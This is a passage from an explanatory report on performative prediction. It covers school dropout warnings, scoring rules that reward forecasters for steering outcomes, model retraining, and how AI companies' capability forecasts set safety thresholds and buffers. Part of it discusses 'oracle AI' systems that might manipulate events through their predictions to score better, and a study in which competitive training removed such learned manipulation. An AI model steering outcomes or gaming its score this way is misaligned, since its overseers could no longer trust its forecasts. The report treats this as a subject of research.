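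*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials of early warning systems, which predict which students are likely to drop out. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, and chose about half of the schools at random to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the systems had no effect on suspensions, low grades or the other outcomes measured. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the 2014 trial struggled to put the system into practice, so the result may reflect how little they used the forecasts.

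If nobody will agree to a lottery, a cut-off can sometimes replace it. Many organisations turn a score into a label, such as "high risk" for everyone below a certain number. People just above and just below the cut-off are almost the same apart from the label, so if their outcomes differ sharply, the label is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It fails if people can adjust their scores to get the label they prefer, or if something else changes at the cut-off. It also measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

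### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Perdomo and colleagues used this design to study the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. Each year, the system used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, including test scores and family income, to estimate the student's chance of finishing high school on time. The department advised schools to attend first to students labeled high-risk, so it hoped these forecasts would be self-defeating.

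The study covered about 215,000 students who had received forecasts in eighth grade. The system ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. As with the hospital models, a good ranking doesn't show whether the forecasts helped anybody.

The labels came from a cut-off of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side for error. Students with an estimated chance below about 0.755 were labelled high-risk, and those above about 0.815 were labelled low-risk. A student at 0.754 had almost the same prospects as one at 0.756, but only the first got priority for help.

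| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates are in the direction the department hoped for, but either could be due to chance. A true effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. A lottery among the same 1,888 students would have given an interval roughly half as wide, because a cut-off study also has to estimate how graduation rises with the score. The department could have run such a lottery by assigning labels at random to students close to the cut-off.

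The estimate also combines all of the label's effects. A former student told The Markup that the system was "already labeling" children instead of giving them a chance (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). If extra tutoring raised graduation by 8 points and lower expectations reduced it by 3, the study would find a gain of 5 points. Nobody can separate the two effects using the state's records. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

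The scores were also too pessimistic. For example, about 80% of White students with a score of around 0.35 graduated on time, about 45 points more than predicted. The warnings may have caused some of this gap, but the high-risk label probably raised graduation by no more than 12 points near the cut-off. Unless help worked far better for students with very low scores, most of the gap was an error in the model.

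Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual forecasts. Five schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and they argue that a forecast based only on a student's school and district would have identified students who could benefit at least as much. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. If they are right, the state should have compared the system with a simpler forecast as well as with no forecast.

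### Scores that reward steering

Employers often pay or promote forecasters for accuracy, and this can give a forecaster a reason to change the outcome. To see why, take the Brier score, a common scoring rule for probabilities. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's penalty is

(F − y)²

If the true probability is p, her expected penalty is

(p − F)² + p(1 − p)

The term (p − F)² comes from the forecaster's error. The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and is largest when p is 0.5. If she can't affect p, she does best by announcing exactly what she believes. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if an honest forecast always has a better expected score than any other.

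When the forecast changes the event's probability p, the forecaster can also reduce her penalty by making the event more predictable. Suppose the chance that a bank fails is R(F) = 0.1 + 0.8F, where F is the forecast probability of failure. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance of failure is 0.5.

| Forecast | Actual chance of failure | Penalty from error | Penalty from uncertainty | Expected penalty |
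|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6F(1 − F), so the honest forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster who wants a good score will announce that the bank is certain to fail or certain to survive, though she believes neither. The two announcements score equally well here. If the response were 0.12 + 0.8F, announcing certain failure would have an expected penalty of 0.08 and announcing certain survival 0.12, so she would get her best score from the forecast that makes the bank most likely to fail.

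Other scoring rules have the same problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even when a self-consistent one exists and people react only weakly. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people might respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is extreme, such as 0 or 1.

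When the Brier score is used for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the event's actual chance by up to half the slope of the response. Suppose that announcing a forecast F makes the chance of the event R(F) = 0.7 + 0.2F, so raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance by two. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the chance it produces, is 87.5%. Announcing 100% has a slightly lower expected penalty, 0.100 instead of 0.109, even though the actual chance is then 90%.

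Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for yes-or-no events that make this error arbitrarily small, but the reward for accuracy would have to vary enormously with the probability. An expert might receive millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. They proved that every such rule has this drawback, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model that includes audits to construct a simple class of rules that deters manipulation of yes-or-no forecasts.

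Oesterheld and colleagues were concerned with AI systems as well as human experts. Some researchers have proposed "oracle AI", which would only make predictions and might therefore be safer than a system that pursues its own goals. But a system trained to score well could still affect the world through its predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways this could happen without anybody intending it. A system might compare the expected scores of several possible predictions before choosing one, or competition might favour the models that score best, including any that do so by steering events.

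### Lying about the option nobody chooses

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these difficulties, since a forecast for each option can stay correct after publication. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. Suppose a health agency must choose between vaccination campaign A, which has a 50% chance of reaching its goal, and campaign B, which has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the agency runs A and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead gives A only a 20% chance, the agency runs B and her expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Her figure for B is correct, and her false figure for A goes undetected because the agency never runs A.

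The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example with these probabilities in 2010. They proved that if a decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this will be the best option.

Boeken and colleagues proved a more general impossibility result. They assumed that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, so a correct conditional forecast exists. Even then, no ordinary scoring rule makes correct forecasts score best for every way the decision might depend on the forecast. If honest figures would lead to an option that is hard to predict, the forecaster can score better by publishing figures that lead to an easier one. Sometimes this requires her to misstate the chances of an outcome under the option that the decision maker then takes.

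### What honest forecasts cost

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker should sometimes choose at random. Suppose the agency runs the better-looking campaign 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and divides the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the choice it made. A penalty on the less likely campaign is then multiplied by 20. Her expected penalty is therefore the sum of the expected undivided penalties for both campaigns, whichever looks better. This is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 if she forecasts honestly, and 0.5275 if she instead forecasts 20% for A.

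The agency now runs the worse campaign one time in 20, which lowers its average chance of success from 50% to 48.75%. If it did so only one time in 1,000, a single unlucky draw would multiply the penalty by 1,000. The forecaster also has to believe that the agency will keep its word. Hudson points out that people often can't commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. For example, a hospital that believes a drug will save a patient's life won't withhold it because of a lottery.

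Hudson's own remedy is to have two or more forecasters compete. With two, each receives her own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects a net score of zero. Suppose one forecaster gives A a 20% chance while her rival honestly says 50%. The agency acts on the more favourable figure for each campaign, so it still runs A. The first forecaster then expects to lose 0.09 to her rival. If she instead gives B a 90% chance, the agency runs B and she expects to lose about 0.42. Steering the agency towards a more predictable campaign doesn't help her, because it would improve both forecasters' scores equally.

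Hudson proves that this arrangement leads to the best option whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only her own forecasts, and that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a toy environment, training AI models to compete in this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. But the main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If forecasters have only estimates, an agency that always acts on the most favourable forecast will tend to follow whoever has overestimated the most. The agency can instead average the forecasts if there are exactly two forecasters and its preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

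Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies that need only one forecaster. One is to pay her mainly for results. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agency and failure 0. The agency pays her that value plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − her Brier penalty). Honest forecasts then earn her 0.65 on average, while steering the agency to B earns about 0.41.

This remedy requires the agency to know beforehand that its options differ in expected value by more than 0.2, because otherwise the bonus might outweigh the difference. The agency also has to put a number on everything it cares about, which may be hard if, for example, a campaign could also affect people's trust in doctors. And the forecaster still has no reason to be accurate about the rejected campaign, as long as that campaign looks worse than the other one.

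The other remedy is to remove the reward for predictability by charging the forecaster only for her own error, (p − F)². In the bank example, the honest forecast of 0.5 would then have a penalty of zero, while announcing 0 or 1 would have a penalty of 0.01. Her employer doesn't know p, but can estimate the error from n outcomes that followed the same forecast. If the event happened in a share s of them, the estimate is

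(s − F)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

This requires at least two outcomes for each action the decision maker takes, so it can't work for a single bank. With only two, the estimate is right on average but very noisy, though more cases would reduce the noise. Suppose two similar banks fail or survive independently after the same forecast. A forecaster who honestly says 0.5 has a measured penalty of 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half. If she says 0, her measured penalty is 0 99% of the time and 1 the other 1%. A forecaster who dislikes risk might therefore still prefer the dishonest forecast.

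This score also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the least harmful of several self-consistent forecasts, because all of them have an expected penalty of zero. In the campaign example, she no longer gains by lying about A, but she doesn't lose either, because the agency never runs A. To penalize the lie, the agency would again have to run each campaign at random some of the time.

### Models that retrain on their own effects

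Developers of machine-learning models face a similar choice between a correct forecast and one that scores well. They fit a model by minimising its loss, a penalty such as the Brier score averaged over many cases. When the data change, they usually retrain the model on the new data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo (first author of the Wisconsin study) and three colleagues, examined what happens when the model caused the change.

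Write L(A, B) for the average loss of model A on the data that appear after developers deploy model B. The paper distinguishes two goals:

- A model M is performatively stable if L(M, M) is no greater than L(N, M) for any other model N. Retraining leaves M unchanged, because no model fits the data that M produces any better.
- M is performatively optimal if L(M, M) is no greater than L(N, N) for any other model N. No other model would have a lower loss after people had reacted to it.

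In the bank example, where a forecast of F makes the chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8F, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. Suppose a model starts by forecasting a zero chance of failure for every bank. Developers see that 10% of banks fail and retrain the model to forecast 0.1. Then 18% fail, and after the next retraining 24.4% fail. Each retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. After ten rounds, the forecast is about 0.45 and the expected loss has risen from 0.10 to almost 0.25.

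Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a stable forecast in this setting is the same as a self-consistent one. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so developers never choose a forecast because it makes banks easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast if no trader has much influence on the price. Calling a forecaster's best-scoring announcement "optimal" is misleading, because that announcement may be dishonest and harmful. But stability isn't a sign of quality either. The airline that kept updating its forecast from its own sales reached a stable forecast of no full-fare passengers.

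Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. *Performative Prediction* proves that it does, and that the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor each round, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/β

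Here ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a single forecast with a squared penalty, this means the slope of R must be between −1 and 1. The slope was 0.8 in the bank example. In the flood town where households had different thresholds, it was about −2.3 near the self-consistent forecast, and the corrections never settled. The paper shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of its assumptions doesn't hold.

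Neural networks don't satisfy the assumption about curvature, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore assumes that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This is more realistic when people see only the predictions, since two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

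People may also change their own data to get a better prediction. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates his symptoms because he knows high-risk patients receive extra follow-up care. *Performative Prediction* treats this behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that researchers who study this behaviour model people's goals directly, while those who study performative prediction assume only that the data change smoothly.

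*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the question that Morgenstern and Simon debated. It shows how to find predictions that influence the data yet pass a chosen set of practical statistical tests, meaning that the tests can't tell them apart from the true outcomes. It concludes that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that causes a bank run could pass all the tests.

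Researchers disagree about what developers should aim for instead. Khosrowi distinguishes two views, according to Fybish and Susnjak's review of 84 works on the subject. On the "appraisal" view, a model's influence can be a benefit. On the "mitigation" view, developers should predict how people will react and adjust the model to counteract the effect. In Wisconsin, a developer who took the appraisal view would ask how many more students graduated, while one who took the mitigation view would raise the scores of students whom schools were likely to help. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because appraisal can allow people's values to undermine a model's credibility and mitigation can give up real benefits.

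To find out whether a model helps, developers also need to know what would happen without it. *Performative Prediction* compares models only with other models. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) adds the option of deploying no model, which makes it possible to define the effect of deployment. For the bank, developers would compare the failure rate under each forecast with the rate when nobody publishes one.

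Boeken and colleagues showed in 2025 that conditional forecasts can remove the conflict between stability and optimality. If the model predicts the outcome of each action, and the forecast affects outcomes only through the action, retraining once can produce a model that is correct, stable and optimal. Optimal here means the smallest error, with no credit for making outcomes more predictable. The result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and some chance of every action happening whatever the model predicts. The hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with a poor predicted chance of survival doesn't meet the last condition.

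## How capability forecasts enter AI safety thresholds

Developers can measure how people react to a model they have released, but they have to forecast what their next model will be able to do. The forecast matters because safeguards take time to put in place. If a company needs nine months to secure its computers against skilled thieves, and starts only when it finds that its newest model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, it will spend those months either exposed to theft or waiting for the security to be ready.

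Since 2023, several leading AI companies have published safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. An if-then commitment is a promise to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches such a threshold.

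GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under a template policy from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the developer also tests for a list of dangerous capabilities and adopts safeguards before its models acquire those capabilities.

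An if-then commitment still depends on forecasts. A town can promise to close its flood gates if the river reaches four metres without predicting when that will happen, but it has to decide in advance that four metres is dangerous, how often to read the gauge, and how early to start closing gates that take hours to move. AI developers similarly have to decide what level of capability would be dangerous, how often to test for it, and how early to start preparing safeguards, but they have to do so without having seen a model reach that level.

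### Which dangers get a threshold

When a developer sets a threshold for one danger but not another, it makes a rough forecast of which one its models could cause first or most severely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns misaligned AI systems (those that might pursue harmful goals of their own) in settings where they could do lasting damage. The fourth concerns AI that automates research and development.

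OpenAI and Google DeepMind made different choices in the policies they published in April and September 2025:

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned systems | Yes | No | Yes, tentatively |
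| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's first policy, from 2023, had also covered persuasion. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, the same year that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ most in practice on cyberattacks. OpenAI sets two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them against many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's policy names no level of cyber capability that requires stronger safeguards, though the company works on cyber misuse and one of its goals with a target date is a system that investigates suspected attacks automatically.

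A developer may test for only part of a danger it has listed. Anthropic's research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. The first reason is a forecast about where automation will come soonest, while the second would apply even if that forecast were wrong.

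Some early thresholds have already turned out to be poor choices. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had first considered didn't require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

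### A threshold that contains a forecast

Most thresholds describe what a model can do when somebody tests it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also depends on what the company expects to happen. Under Anthropic's current wording, its models cross it in either of two ways:

1. They could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
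2. The company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the increase.

The policy explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their training methods three times as efficient. "Effective compute", a measure that combines the two, then grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase.

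The earlier rate has to be the rate without significant help from AI. Anthropic has to estimate this rate because nobody can observe it once everybody uses AI tools, just as nobody can observe what the price of wheat would have been without a forecast.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for accelerated AI progress several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where a chip shortage would have cut progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this doesn't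 count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway acceleration.

The word "expects" mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic declared in a filing that the threshold had been met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing.

A good argument for including expectations is that a company that waits until it has measured a doubling may have lost a year it could have spent preparing. But no test of an existing model can confirm or refute the expectation, and the company's response may affect whether the doubling happens. If Anthropic expected a doubling, slowed its research to build safeguards, and then saw no doubling, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the forecast was self-defeating or had been wrong from the start.

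### How often to test

A developer has to test often enough that a model can't pass from harmless to dangerous between tests. In their first policies, all three companies tied at least some of their testing to growth in effective compute, but they chose very different intervals. OpenAI planned to test whenever it more than doubled, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, and the 81-fold growth that would count as double the rate, give a sense of how long these intervals are:

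| First policy | Increase between tests | Time at ninefold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Tests tied to increases in compute come sooner when progress speeds up, whereas tests on a fixed schedule rely on a forecast of how much capabilities can change between tests. But tests tied to compute can miss improvements made after training, such as better tools or more time to reason, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added three-month limits between tests.

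Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It extended the limit to six months so that its staff could test more thoroughly. A rushed test that understates what a model can do gives no early warning, but a longer gap between tests leaves more time for capabilities to increase unnoticed.

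Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and any internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI tests new frontier models before deployment. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's policy refer to regular tests with an "alert threshold", meant to show when a model may become dangerous before the next test. To set this threshold, Google DeepMind has to forecast how fast its models will improve.

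### How large the buffer has to be

A safety buffer is the gap between the capability that triggers preparation and the capability judged dangerous. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs nine months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test, so the company doesn't notice for three months. The buffer must therefore cover at least 12 months of progress.

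If the capability doubles every eight months, it doubles one and a half times in 12 months and grows 2.8-fold. The company should set its trigger 2.8 times below the danger level. In general,

buffer = 2^((T + S) / D)

Here T is the number of months between tests, S the number of months the safeguards take, and D the doubling time in months.

The result depends heavily on D, the doubling time, and forecasters have had to revise their estimates of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

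| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Buffer if capability doubles every 8 months | Buffer if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Suppose the company considers a model dangerous once it can do cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. At the slower rate, the company should start preparing when a model can do 14-hour tasks, and at the faster rate, when a model can do tasks of just under 7 hours.

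A company that set its buffer for the slower rate would have seven months at the faster rate instead of 12. If three of those months passed before the next test, it would have four months left to build safeguards that take nine. The safeguards would be ready five months after the model became dangerous, and by then the model could do tasks about twice as long as the 40-hour limit. Monthly tests wouldn't be enough to fix this, but cutting the time to build safeguards from nine months to four would make the old buffer of 2.8 large enough again.

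Planning for a rate between the two doesn't solve the problem either. If the company thinks the two rates equally likely and plans for a doubling time of about 6.4 months, its buffer will be 3.7. At the faster rate that lasts just under nine months, so the safeguards could still be three months late. A late trigger may allow a catastrophe, whereas an early one wastes some money and effort. The company should therefore err on the safer side of its central forecast, as the clinic does when it orders extra vaccine.

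The last row of the table applies if the safeguards already exist, or if the company stops work when a model reaches the trigger and resumes only once they are in place. The buffer then only has to cover the time between tests, so a credible promise to pause can replace a forecast of how long safeguards will take. Under its 2023 policy, which relied on such a promise, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase. At ninefold growth a year, the buffer would have lasted 9.8 months, and up to 7.6 months could have passed before a test. That left about two months, enough time to run the tests but not to build a new security system.

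Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It thought the risk was small while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. Version 3.4 of its policy contains no fixed buffer, and neither do the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

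### When the measure misses the danger

All of these multiples depend on the measure tracking the danger. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. An attacker may need a model to do several things well, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and avoiding detection. If the model is very bad at avoiding detection, its task length could double several times with little effect on the danger. If it then learned to avoid detection, the danger could jump while its task length hardly changed, and no multiple would protect against that.

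The choice of measure matters even more if companies share it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become dangerous by reasoning for longer without any change in its perplexity.

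When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, its developer may treat the threshold as crossed. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical cyber level. This resembles the fruit grower's rule of heating her orchard when the chance of frost reaches 10%. But she can work out her 10% from the cost of heating and the value of her fruit, whereas "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance to one manager and a 40% chance to another.

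### Levels left for later

Anthropic first planned to define each level of danger one step ahead, so that it would have tests for the next level by the time its models reached the current one. In March 2025 it dropped this commitment because it found that capabilities didn't arrive in neat groups. OpenAI's 2025 policy named a Critical level for each danger but did not yet specify the safeguards for it. Until OpenAI specified them, it was to halt development of any model that reached that level.

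Anthropic now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make at future levels, and avoids fixed lists of safeguards because it considers them "overly rigid". For novel weapons, for example, the developer should make a strong case that neither using its models nor stealing them would make an attack significantly more likely.

A company has less to forecast if it promises a good argument that its security is adequate instead of committing to a fixed list of tools. Nobody in 2023 knew which security tools would work best in 2027, and a company bound to an old list might waste money on obsolete ones. But outsiders can check a list. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He also thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't state any red lines.

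The policy partly addresses this objection. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy doesn't give them a veto.

Anthropic's promise to pause also depends on a forecast about other companies. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has strong safeguards. Otherwise it may still pause, but it hasn't promised to. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But when several companies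 are close in capability, clear evidence about what all the others will soon do may be very hard to get.

### Safety goals with dates

The most explicit forecast in these documents is in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company keeps separate from the policy and updates often. Anthropic considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have met most of its listed safety goals by then.

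The roadmap, as of October 2026, gives a target date for each current goal. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic plans to have an automated system for investigating attacks, and it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI check them for threats. Its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to its internal systems, is due on July 1, 2027, several months after the earliest date Anthropic gives for automated research.

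These goals are a mixture of forecast, plan and commitment, much like the sales figures that Holt saw companies "adopt" at meetings. Anthropic describes them as public goals and not hard commitments. It also attaches a level of confidence to some of them, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* records what happened:

- It was highly confident of finishing a report on data retention by April 1, 2026, and finished on March 29.
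- It had moderate confidence that by January 2027 it could find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026. Its automated system matched or beat the best outside entry in all 24 comparisons.
- It moved the deadline for a study of extreme security practices from May 15 to September 30, 2026, and then broadly achieved the goal.
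- It retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their published principles less than three weeks after the deadline. It had done much of the work, but less testing of its own safety arguments than it had intended.

This is a better record than most organisations publish, but Anthropic set the goals, judged the results and could change the deadlines. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from "moderate confidence", which could mean 50% or 75%. The forecast for early 2027 is even harder to score, because the claim that automated research was plausible by then could be true even if it doesn't happen.

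### Forecasts fixed in law

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something closer to a testable forecast. Companies that sign it must divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainty, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. For example, a company might put a 20% chance on exceeding that tier by June 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of that year.

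Regulators could compare an AI company's capability forecasts with what happened, but the company partly controls the outcome because it decides when to train its next model and how to test it. Its forecast is therefore partly a prediction of its own conduct, like a student's forecast of when she will finish her thesis. A company that wanted to look accurate could delay a model or interpret a borderline test result in favor of its forecast.

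Other laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

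Compute thresholds have the advantage that a company can usually tell before training whether it will cross one, because it has to buy or rent the computers. The legislators' forecast that models above the line will be the risky ones is uncertain. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, developers can match a 10^25 model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below the line. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more models that nobody considers dangerous will cross it. The Commission can change the figure or designate models below it, but somebody has to notice that the forecast has gone out of date.

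### How these forecasts might affect what happens

A forecast that dangerous AI abilities will arrive soon may prompt developers to build safeguards. Anthropic hopes for this effect and describes its roadmap as a "forcing function" that helps departments work together. Its early success in testing its own safeguards is consistent with the effect, but it may simply have chosen a goal it could easily meet. If the effect is real, a forecast that these abilities will cause harm in 2027 defeats itself by prompting safeguards that prevent the harm, though a forecast that they will arrive that year can still be correct.

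A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can also discourage developers from building safeguards that would not be ready in time. In May 2026, Anthropic moved staff and money from its study of extreme security to more general improvements, partly because it doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within the next one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October, it was planning to run some systems in isolated environments after all.

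A forecast that a dangerous ability is far off may lead a company to put off building safeguards. If the company expects the ability in ten years, it has little reason to pay for protection now. If the ability then arrives in three, the company will be less prepared than if nobody had made a forecast. The forecast would then help cause the harm it had made seem remote. Evidence for this effect is hard to find because companies rarely publish lists of safeguards they decided not to build. Researchers could look for it by comparing budgets before and after a company revised its forecast, if they could get the figures.

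If a company publishes that it expects automated research in early 2027, rivals may spend more to avoid falling behind, which would help make the forecast come true. The effect may be small, because rivals also have their own test results and can watch each other's products. The EU code reduces this risk by having companies send their full estimates to regulators and publish only a summary, if anything. Publication could also help if rivals copied the safety goals as well as the schedule, as Anthropic hopes they will.

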